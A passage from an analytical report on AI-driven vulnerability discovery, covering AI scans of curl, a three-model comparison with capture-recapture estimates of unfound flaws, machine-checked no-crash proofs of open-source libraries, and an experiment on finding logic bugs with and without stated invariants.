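The evidence for that gap is strong. AI scanners found hundreds of faults that years of analysers and fuzzing had missed, and by December 2025 AI tools had found all three of curl's pending CVEs, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *Daniel's week* of December 13. Stenberg was also hard to persuade, and was still complaining about worthless AI-written reports at the start of 2026, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. But the conventional tools ran first, and the developers fixed what those tools found, so the record shows what conventional tools missed but not what AI scanners would have missed if they had run first. Li and colleagues'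 benchmark also supports the gap but partly shares this problem.

### Searching for variants of past CVEs

In July Stenberg linked to the full report of the Mythos scan, *curl security review log* (2026). An operator directed several copies of the model working in parallel. They read about 64,000 lines one by one, searched more widely for risky patterns, and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

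The scan then grouped curl's 188 published CVEs into recurring kinds and looked for each kind in places the original CVEs didn't cover. This step, which was the productive one, is variant analysis without a person modelling each known flaw by hand.

One of these kinds is mistaken connection reuse. To save time, curl keeps a connection open after a transfer and reuses it for later transfers to the same server. This is safe only if a later transfer has the same security settings, and about 22 past CVEs came from reuse that curl should have refused. The scan checked whether curl compares the settings that affect a connection before reusing it. It found that curl skipped comparing encryption settings for some mail connections. It also found that a check on login keys, added to fix a 2023 CVE, always compared two empty values and so always passed.

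The past CVEs had in effect given the scanner the invariant that curl may reuse a connection for a new transfer only if every relevant security setting matches. Each violation is an implementation bug, but the recurrence suggests a weakness in the design. The settings are kept separate from the list of settings to compare, and apparently nothing forces the two to agree, so a developer who adds a setting can forget to add it to the list. The repairs proposed in the log fix the individual faults but don't change this design.

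All five "confirmed" findings came from the variant search or extensions of it, and are listed in the log as matching the pattern of past curl CVEs, so it isn't surprising that none was a new kind of flaw. The scan could have found an unfamiliar flaw only during the file reading, which concentrated on memory errors. The variant search was also incomplete. The log's counts for its eight kinds of flaw add up to about 124, so roughly a third of curl's past CVEs seem to have had no search of their own. Stenberg didn't choose the instructions, and it is unclear whether the operator or the model came up with the plan.

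The scan tried one method that depends less on past CVEs. It presented seven test certificates, most of them malformed or unusual, to builds of curl with five different encryption libraries, and compared which ones each build accepted. This comparison, called a differential oracle, showed that two libraries accepted certificates they should have refused. According to the log, both failures had precedents among curl's CVEs.

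The log also helps explain why the team rejected most of the findings. A finding counted as confirmed only if it met several conditions, such as that no earlier check could prevent the fault and that the code was reachable in a normal build. For two of the five findings, the scan also reproduced the behaviour in a running program. The team accepted only one finding, so it did not consider at least one of the reproduced behaviours a vulnerability.

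For example, one of the reproduced findings is that curl, with some encryption libraries, accepts a setting for checking a proxy's certificate and then ignores it. But the manual names the libraries that support the setting. Running curl can show that it ignores the setting, but not whether it should give users an error message.

### What later scans found

Stenberg's post prompted a rush of reports. The next release, in June 2026, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any previous curl release. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE (2026) claims that it found six of them, that the next AI security company found three, and that researchers using Anthropic's models and researchers using OpenAI's found one each. All six of AISLE's findings were very probably in the code that Mythos had scanned in May. The table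 sorts the findings from both scanners into the log's eight kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Past CVEs (approximate) | "Confirmed" by Mythos, May | AISLE's CVEs, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken connection reuse | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| Identity check missing or weaker with some libraries | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials leaked on a redirect | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Host name matched wrongly for cookies or security rules | 10 | 0 | 0 |
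| Access outside a buffer | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory used after release or released twice | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Attack on the switch to encryption | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mishandled password file | 5 | 0 | 1 |

AISLE's findings all fit kinds that the log had listed from past CVEs. This supports Stenberg's statement about novelty with results from a different scanner. It also means that Mythos missed familiar flaws. Three of AISLE's six were memory errors, although the log had reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. (The log counts its own finding in that row as a logic bug, but by its own description the fault could cause curl to release memory twice.)

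The oldest of the six had been in curl since 2001. According to OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, curl did not compare the options for a client's private key before reusing a connection. The Mythos log records that these options were considered and judged safe because they belong to a certificate that curl does compare. The variant search therefore seems to have checked the relevant options but missed the flaw.

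On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then scanned the code and filed 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs, as Fort (2026) describes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. The six included another case of memory being used after its release and another of a connection being reused by mistake. Fort, who works for AISLE, presents the result as six to zero. Curl's own team accepted the six, but the score isn't a fair measure of the tools, because the developers had already fixed what Mythos reported earlier and the effort behind each run is unknown. The episode does show that an empty list from one scanner is weak evidence that code is clean. Estimating what remains unfound takes several separate searches of the same code.

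*A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AISLE's tools had led to 35 curl CVEs by October, more than any other group or person had found. That month's release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first of high severity since 2023. Stenberg published a post the same day called "A UAF turned RCE", which refers to a program using memory after it has been freed, in a way that lets an attacker run code remotely. The post is probably about the high-severity flaw. If so, curl's most serious vulnerability in three years also belonged to a familiar class.

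In November, OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The patch proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

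The false discovery rate depends on what counts as a correct report. If only vulnerabilities count, 40 of the 45 reports were wrong, or 89%. If any genuine fault counts, four were wrong, or 9%. The first rate is about as high as that of CodeQL's warnings in Li and colleagues' test on live C and C++ projects, and the second is about as low as Codex's. The curl team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a low acceptance rate isn't evidence that the scanners had become worse.

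Stenberg's later statements mostly refine his earlier view. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. His accounts of the AISLE audit and the OSS-Scanner results don't mention a new kind of vulnerability either.

### What a comparison with human reporters would need

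The absence of new kinds of flaw is hard to interpret without knowing how often people find them. Human auditors of curl have mostly found familiar flaws too. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in 2022, and its report, *cURL* (2022), lists 14 findings. They include memory that curl freed twice, a comparison of secrets whose timing could leak information, and a parser that accepted invalid port numbers. Four consultants did most of the work, with access to the source code, documentation and fuzzing tools, according to Trail of Bits (2022). These findings don't show that people are unable to discover new classes of flaw.

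A rough calculation shows how little a short record can reveal. Suppose that a share p of all confirmed vulnerabilities belongs to a new class, and that each finding is independent of the others. The chance that n findings include no new class is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1%, a dozen findings would include no new class 89% of the time. It would take about 300 findings to bring that chance down to 5%, and curl had published only 188 CVEs in total when Mythos scanned it. The 1% is only an illustration, but if p is that low, a scanner that finds new classes as often as the average human reporter would probably have produced the results Stenberg saw.

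Heavy auditing has left fewer flaws to find in curl, which makes the sample small. But it has also removed the easy, familiar ones, which might raise the share of unusual flaws among the rest. Mythos found over 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which had far more left to find, and Mozilla said that elite human researchers could have found every one of them, according to Paganini. That judgement is about difficulty and doesn't settle whether any of the 270 belonged to a new class, because people can find new classes too.

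A fair comparison would give people and AI scanners the same version of the code and the same amount of time. Either both groups or neither would have the list of past CVEs. The judges would need to agree on a definition of a new class beforehand and assess the reports without knowing who or what had written them. CWE labels wouldn't be enough, because a new kind of flaw can fit under a broad existing entry. For example, OSV lists the flaw from 2001 under "Authentication Bypass by Primary Weakness", which could describe many mechanisms.

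The test would also have to cover several programs, including some that work together, because classes such as HTTP desync arise when two systems interpret the same request differently. An AI system built to invent web attacks discovered a new class, Shared-Parser Confusion, so the curl record doesn't establish a limit on AI in general.

The human group would be hard to find. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. Reports from before AI scanners are a poor substitute because the code had more easy flaws left to find then. Researchers would probably have to recruit people and forbid them to use AI.

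Since October 26, 2026, curl has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so outsiders can now check most new reports for unfamiliar kinds of flaws, which makes it easier to classify what AI-assisted reporters find.

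## Three AI models searching the same code

The curl scans ran one after another while developers kept fixing the code, so the results don't show how much AI scanners would agree about the same software. In November 2026 Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, published a more direct comparison in which three models searched the same three open-source projects. Together they reported 121 distinct potential issues, only one of which all three models found.

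### Echo's test

Echo tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), ends by promoting an Echo product that runs several models over the same code, so the company gains if readers conclude that one model isn't enough.

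Two of the projects are libraries from Maven, which distributes mostly Java code, and the third is a JavaScript package. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that all the models used the same search framework and each ran once per project. The models produced 446 findings. According to Mitchell (2026) in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives. Of the 121 issues left, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

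Agreement among the models was a poor sign that a finding was real. All three flagged eight of the raw findings, and Echo's filter rejected seven of those. *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan AISI, a government institute that evaluates AI, suggests looking first at the issues that several models report. Echo's result counts against that suggestion, though eight findings is a small sample.

The models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical severity, and Echo tried to exploit each of these. Testing confirmed 31 of them as high severity. Another 11 exploits worked but did much less damage than the model had reported, and 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the three models being tested, wrote the exploits for all three models' findings. The filter seems to have been the only check on the other 66 issues, which had lower ratings.

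Echo has not said how many of the 121 candidate issues the projects' maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities. It withheld the projects' names because it was still disclosing the issues to them. Maintainers can reject an issue even when it has a working demonstration, as the curl team did with at least one behaviour that Mythos had reproduced.

### Estimating what all three missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If few fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake must hold many that nobody has caught. Software engineers estimate defects the same way, treating each inspector's list as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the practice to Eick and colleagues, who tried it on 13 reviews of requirements and designs but didn't know the true number of defects in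 any of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a later study that used the method on language models' audits of web applications.

Suppose each of Echo's three models has the same chance p of finding any given issue, independently of the others. Let r be the odds, p/(1 − p). Exactly one model can find an issue in three ways, and so can exactly two. Changing one model's miss to a hit multiplies the probability by r, so issues found by two models should be r times as common as issues found by one. In Echo's data r is 20/100, or 0.2, which means each model finds about one issue in six.

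There is only one way for all three models to miss an issue, so issues with one finder should be 3r times as common as issues with none. Here 3r is 0.6, and 100/0.6 is about 167. Writing f₁ for the number of issues with one finder and f₂ for the number with two, this becomes the estimator of the statistician Anne Chao for three lists:

unseen issues ≈ f₁² / (3f₂) = (2/3) × f₁² / (2f₂)

total ≈ 121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

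On this estimate, the three models together found about 42% of the issues. A standard approximation that accounts only for chance gives a 95% interval of roughly 210 to 420 for the total number of issues.

### How the assumptions move the estimate

The formula undercounts unseen issues because some issues are harder to find than others. It estimates the odds of discovery from issues that at least one model found, and those tend to be the easier ones. Suppose there were 40 easy issues, which each model finds half the time, and 400 hard ones, which each model finds one time in ten. On average, about 112 issues would be found by exactly one model and 26 by exactly two. The formula would estimate about 163 unseen issues, but the true number would be about 297. For this reason, statisticians treat Chao's figure as a lower bound.

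The estimate is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold, and several of them could fail in ways that make it too high. If one model finds far more than the others, or if each model specialises in its own kind of issue, the lists overlap less and the estimate rises. Mythos had the most findings that passed validation, although GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. A shared framework that sends every model to the same files would instead increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

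False findings matter more, because a mistake that only one model makes adds to f₁, which the formula squares. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem with "ghosts", nonexistent animals that laboratory errors add to the data and that never appear in a second sample. If the thirteen findings that failed Echo's exploitation test were each reported by only one model, removing them would cut the estimate from 288 to about 234. If half of the 100 single-model findings were false, the estimate would fall to about 113, which is below the number of issues Echo reported.

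Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same issue. Japan AISI ran three generally available models once each on one codebase and got 15, 13 and 13 findings. The first model's total was higher partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place or path. If Echo's models did the same and Echo didn't merge all of these separate reports, the unmerged ones would look like issues that only one model had found.

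### Flaws that leave no trace in the overlap

A more basic limit is that the formula cannot account for flaws that no model has any chance of finding, because they add nothing to f₁, f₂ or the number that all three found. The estimate of 167 unseen issues would be the same, and still a valid lower bound, whether the projects contained no such flaws or ten thousand.

Architectural flaws could easily fall into this group, sometimes because even a capable model isn't given what it needs to find them. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that the company chose libraries "whose whole job is to read data from strangers". A fault in how an application and a separate login service divide their checks lies outside any such library, so no model could find it there, just as no one could identify the bank's missing ownership check with certainty from the account service alone. Echo's published figures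 don't sort the 121 issues by class, so they don't show whether any were architectural flaws.

Adding a different kind of searcher would help only in part. People who reviewed the design documents might find some of these flaws, and their list could be compared with the three models' lists. But if the models had no chance of finding these flaws, none would appear on both the reviewers' list and a model's, so the overlap wouldn't show how many the reviewers had missed.

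A benchmark with known answers has a version of the same problem. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 CVEs that their own company, AISLE, had discovered with its scanner. They told each model which files to examine. When the models also received a short generated briefing on the code, 21 of the CVEs were found by all ten models within four passes, and 11 were found by none. They could count those 11 misses only because AISLE's scanner had already found the flaws, and the 95 couldn't include any flaw that the scanner couldn't find.

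### Why models agreed in an earlier study

In an earlier study, models recognised largely the same vulnerabilities. In *QuiLL*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4 and much smaller ones from Meta and Microsoft, code extracts for 15 known CVEs. Each model had to judge whether the code was vulnerable and explain why. Nearly all the models explained certain CVEs correctly, but there were several others that no model got right. Safdar and colleagues suggest that models handle familiar patterns well and rare ones badly because the training data lack diversity.

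Shared training data could explain the contrast with Echo. Descriptions and patches for QuiLL's CVEs are public, so all five models may have learned from the same pages, whereas most of Echo's issues were presumably unreported. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since its 14 models' successes overlapped more on real CVEs than on artificial variants. However, that study tested repair, and the artificial variants were also harder, which would reduce the overlap in successes whatever the models trained on.

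QuiLL's design also made the models more likely to agree. In half the runs, the models received similar vulnerabilities and their fixes from a database of CVEs published up to July 2024. The test CVEs date from 2023, so unless the researchers removed them from the database, a model may have seen the answer among its examples. Each model also received only a short extract of code, so none could miss a flaw by failing to open the right file.

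Echo's models had to choose where to look, so chance could affect their results more. Smith describes a flaw in the JavaScript package that lets malformed input stop a service. Mythos found it, but GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that part while looking for a different kind of attack. This might reflect lasting differences between the models, but each ran only once, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 would open the file on another run.

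Echo's totals don't show whether the models have different blind spots either. If a single model had a one-in-six chance of finding each of 288 issues, three runs would, on average, produce 100 issues found once, 20 found twice and 1.3 found all three times. Echo's three models produced 100, 20 and 1. The first two figures match because the estimates of 288 issues and a one-in-six chance were calculated from them, but the third is a separate, though weak, check. Low overlap is expected when each search finds a small share of the issues, so it isn't evidence on its own that the models miss different things.

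Repeated runs of one model vary. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same scan ten times on one version of an image library. Each run reported 125 to 147 findings. Together, the runs covered 243 distinct places in the code, only 56 of which appeared every time. The runs still agreed far more than Echo's models did. About three quarters of a second run's findings repeated the first run's, while two of Echo's models shared roughly one finding in six. But the scanner gave its model the same candidate places in every run, so the variation came almost entirely from changed verdicts. A model that chooses where to look in the code might vary more.

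Chance may also affect familiar flaws less. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the scanner vendor Snyk, 85% of the model findings that matched reports from Snyk's own analyser recurred in all five identical runs, compared with 14% of the models' other findings. About half of those other findings appeared only once. This would fit both the agreement in QuiLL and the disagreement in Echo's test, although some of the unstable findings were probably false alarms rather than hard-to-find vulnerabilities.

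Some evidence suggests that the models themselves differ in what they find. In HoF-Bench, four passes of the best model found 65 of the 95 CVEs, while one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Three of those four passes came from weaker models, so even this small gain suggests that the models miss different vulnerabilities. However, the researchers chose the four models after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favor of the combination. SRLabs, a security consultancy, likewise reports that four models found different kinds of vulnerability in two codebases, with Claude strongest at architectural reasoning.

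These explanations are compatible, and Echo's single runs can't show how much each contributed. Running each model several times on Echo's three projects would show how much its findings vary by chance. If the findings from two Mythos runs overlapped no more than those from a Mythos run and a GLM-5.3 run, chance would be enough to explain the disagreement.

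## Machine-checked proofs that software cannot crash

No matter how many scanners search a program, their reports can't show how many flaws they all missed. Formal verification avoids this problem for one property at a time. Someone writes the property as a precise statement, called a specification, and then proves mathematically that every run of the program satisfies it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published machine-checked proofs that 123 open-source libraries cannot crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer takes years of expert effort, as it used to. The best-known older example of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4's specification alone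 took experts years. Anthropic says its project took a few weeks.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes, Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected outcome of existing tests as a property of the compiled program. For an entry point P, the property is roughly

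for every input x under 64 MB, P exits normally when run on x

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The proof therefore also covers any rule the test's author asserted, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. If Claude made a mistake, Rocq's kernel, which does the checking, would reject the proof. This is much stronger confirmation than in the Mythos scan of curl, where the AI confirmed its own findings.

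*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read those lines, because the kernel checks them. People still have to trust the kernel, the model of how the processor and operating system behave, and the statement of each property.

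### Why a proof covers inputs that no test tried

No fuzzer could try a meaningful share of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB. A proof covers whole groups of inputs at once. For example, to show that a loop never reads past the end of a buffer, the prover finds an invariant, such as "the position is never greater than the buffer's length", then shows that it holds when the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. Those two steps cover every input, however many times the loop runs.

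Rare inputs get no special treatment. Suppose that a file format marks each block of data with a four-byte type code, and that for one obscure code the program forgets to check the block's length. A fuzzer that chose the code at random would have one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, of reaching the faulty branch on each try. After a billion tries its chance of having reached it would be

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 21%

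Real fuzzers do better than this, especially if someone supplies a sample file that contains the code. But a proof must cover the branch as a separate case whether or not anyone has such a file. For that branch, the prover must show that the program reads only inside the block. It can't, because the program never checked the length, and the step it fails to prove points to the fault.

Faults like this were common in the OSS-Fuzz libraries. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some were logic bugs. Others were buffer overflows, which are among the most familiar vulnerability classes, and one of these, in the XML library libexpat, became CVE-2026-56132. If curl's experience is a guide, most of the hundreds are probably ordinary bugs and not vulnerabilities.

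An unfinished proof doesn't always mean a bug, since the property may be true but too hard for the model to prove. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets whose proofs Claude couldn't finish, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Other targets evidently did need changes, so their proofs would apply only to the repaired versions, not to copies people had already installed.

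### The conditions on the guarantee

Each condition in the theorem excludes something that could go wrong in practice.

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Input under 64 MB | Faults that need a larger input |
| Specified entry points, about two per library | Functions and settings that those tests never use |
| Program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design | Versions compiled for other processors |
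| One thread | Conflicts between parallel tasks |
| Static program, with its libraries built in | Libraries that the program loads when it starts |
| Modelled Linux and a fixed memory budget | Faulty hardware, and any behaviour of Linux that the model gets wrong |

The proofs cover only the RISC-V versions of these libraries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem as acknowledging that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library. The proofs are still good evidence about those versions, because a fault in the source code would usually appear on every processor.

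Extending the proofs to x86 is hard partly because x86 code is more complicated. Leip, who works at the security company Zellic, points out that strcmp, a routine that compares pieces of text, has 14 instructions in its RISC-V version and 316 in its x86 version. Zellic and its partner V12 have nevertheless proved a security property for a complete x86 program. Their theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins, so "verified" here doesn't mean that the program can't crash.

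Working on compiled code has a large advantage because the proof also covers mistakes by the compiler and faults in any library built into the program. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an earlier test, with 105 million runs of a program that its developers had verified in Lean, another proof checker. The runs exposed no memory errors in the application's own code, but they exposed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the support code that Lean programs depend on.

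### Proving the wrong statement

When a proof's conditions hold, no violation of the stated property can go unnoticed. But Tolmach and Klaus warn that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result," and the proof can't show whether the property was the right one.

In one example from mathematics, someone claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. An AI tool that translates mathematics into formal statements added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. The same can happen with software if a specification assumes something about the input that is never true.

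Tolmach and Klaus cite several studies in which language models wrote specifications that did not match what was intended. In one, the checker accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to. In another, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this problem, but their examples are specific enough to check.

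Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids much of this risk because the properties came from existing tests and the proofs are about the compiled program itself rather than a model's description of it. The trade-off is that the property proved is modest. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved two stronger properties. One is that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, and the other is that a new interpreter for part of the Python language matches a formal account of how Python behaves.

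The Python case shows how people can test a specification. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new verified interpreter and the ordinary one it was meant to imitate, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The two differed on roughly 850 programs, and all the differences were known edge cases. The comparison was possible only because an ordinary Python interpreter already existed, and most programs have no such reference.

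### A program that never crashes and shows the wrong records

Consider a service that shows customers their records. It handles each request from a logged-in customer in four steps:

1. Read the record number n from the request.
2. Return an error unless n is between 1 and N, the number of records.
3. Fetch record n from memory.
4. Send it to the customer.

It is easy to prove that this program never crashes. Step 2 guarantees that n is in range, so step 3 always reads a record that exists. But if the customer who owns record 7 asks for record 8, the number is in range and the service sends somebody else's record. The theorem is still true. The service has broken a different rule:

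for every request r, if the reply contains record n, then the customer who sent r owns record n

The no-crash property doesn't cover customers or ownership, so a longer proof or a better prover wouldn't reveal the missing ownership check. The program never crashes, with or without that check. In a paired test like those of Ding and colleagues, a no-crash proof would therefore clear both the vulnerable version and the repaired one.

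*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls rules such as memory safety "universal properties". Anthropic and Theorem could apply one such property to 239 entry points, but the ownership rule needs its own specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls rules like the ownership rule implicit. A model can look for violations of them with an informal correctness proof, which no proof kernel checks.

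### What a proof of ownership would require

A specification for the records service would first have to define ownership. It might say that a database table lists each record's owner, but then someone must decide how to handle joint accounts. It would also have to define "the customer who sent r", which depends on how the login works.

The rule above is also too weak. An error message could reveal that record 8 exists, or a total could include other customers' money, without the reply containing anybody's record. A stronger rule compares two runs. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in records that customer u doesn't own. Then

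for every request r from u: Reply(D, r) = Reply(D′, r)

If changes to other people's records never affect what user u sees, then u can't learn anything about those records from the replies. But this rule forbids some features a bank may want, such as showing a customer the name of the person they are about to pay. Someone has to list the exceptions, and if one of them is too broad, the proof will succeed even though the software leaks data.

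The proof would also have to cover every part of the system that shares responsibility for the rule. In the earlier example of the bank, the front service guarantees only a login, while the account service assumes an ownership check. To prove the ownership rule for the whole bank, one has to show that the guarantee implies the assumption:

u has logged in ⇒ u owns the requested account

This is false, so the proof fails where the two services meet. Formal verification can therefore expose an architectural flaw, but only if someone states a rule for the whole system, because separate proofs of the two services could both succeed despite the flaw.

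KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, had a similar failure in April 2026. Runtime Verification reports that it lost $292 million although every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required. The attackers had compromised the systems around those components. Proofs of the same specifications, like the audits, would not have covered those systems. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* argues that formal methods help because the person writing a specification has to name everyone the system trusts. That is a good reason to write a specification, though the writer can still leave someone out.

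Some proofs cover program-specific rules. The developers of the Monad blockchain proved that accepted transactions can pay their fees, and *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that their verification work exposed bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a more ambitious effort from Google, proves security properties of the messaging protocol Signal in compiled code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

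The Signal project also suggests how to divide the work between people and AI. An AI agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs without supervision. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The trusted lines include the model of the processor, which other projects can reuse.

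For the records service, the people who decide who may see which record would have to approve the rule, with help from someone who can read formal notation. They could test the specification by deleting the ownership check from the code and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover ownership. This test finds only the omissions that someone thinks to try. A model could draft the rule instead, perhaps by inferring it from similar systems, but if it works only from code that lacks the ownership check, its draft specification may omit the rule too.

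## Finding 21 logic bugs with and without the rule they break

Proving that the records service respects ownership requires a written ownership rule. An AI scanner can search without a written rule, but it might search much better with one. In December 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the difference. Its model Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs, sometimes with only the source code and sometimes also with a statement of the invariant, the rule that the bug breaks. When reviewing the code, it found 11 bugs without the invariant and 20 with it.

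The problem is much older than language models. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) says that a major obstacle to finding a system's errors is working out its correctness rules, because developers often leave them undocumented.

### The bugs and the scoring

The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, and developers have fixed all of them. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists nine in SQLite, a small database engine in many phones and browsers; eight in image-png, a Rust library for reading and writing PNG images; and three in zstd and one in Brotli, both of which compress data. The invariants of such programs are mostly about correct results.

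In every trial the model received the source code from before the fix and never saw the patch. In the "blind" trials it had to infer the invariant from the code. In the "informed" trials the researchers supplied the invariant too. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After the run, a grader tried the inputs on the program from before the fix, P, and the program from after it, P′. An input x counted as a rediscovery if the two gave different outputs or return values:

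P(x) ≠ P′(x)

This is a differential oracle, and it exists only for bugs that somebody has already fixed. Scoring took place after the run, so the model couldn't use the grader to check its progress.

The scoring did not penalize wrong inputs, so a model that submitted 999 useless inputs and one good one scored the same as a model that submitted only the good one. The experiment therefore measures recall but leaves the false discovery rate unknown. The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant, but an input could trigger a bug by luck. Hu and colleagues found that correct verdicts often rest on bad reasoning, which is a reason to doubt the assumption, although finding an input that triggers a bug by luck is harder than guessing yes or no.

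### Four methods applied to one small bug

An invented example shows how the four methods differ. A function shortens headlines to fit a screen and should return at most n characters. If a headline is longer than that, the function keeps the first n characters and then adds an ellipsis, which is one more character. The result has n + 1 characters and nothing crashes. The invariant is

length(result) ≤ n

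In agentic code review, the model explores the code and looks for behaviour that seems wrong. It might infer the function's purpose from its name and comments, notice that it adds the ellipsis after cutting the text, and test it with a long headline.

In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show case by case, in ordinary language, that the function obeys the rule. If the headline has at most n characters, the function returns it unchanged and the rule holds. If the headline is longer, the model has to show that n + 1 ≤ n, which is false, so the proof fails. The failed case describes an input that exposes the bug.

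No proof checker verifies these arguments, unlike the proofs Anthropic published in October, so a mistaken argument could hide a bug. A false bug report matters less, because someone can run the input to check it. Tolmach and Klaus think formalising code helps find bugs because it forces a model to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. They cite Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts.

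In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes a check and a fuzzer generates inputs until one fails it. Here the check is an assertion that stops the program if the result is longer than n, and the inputs are headlines. Without the assertion, every run ends normally and the fuzzer reports no bug.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. An engine represents the headline's length as L and follows both branches of the function, recording the condition L ≤ n for one and L > n for the other. At the end of each branch, it uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to check whether the result could be longer than n. On the second branch, the solver finds an example, such as n = 4 and L = 5. In the model-driven version, a language model directs the engine.

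All four methods work on the headline function once the rule is known. Real programs are much less forgiving.

### What Mythos 5 found

Anthropic ran each method three times on each bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. Each number in the table is out of 21.

| Method | Without the invariant | With the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
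| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

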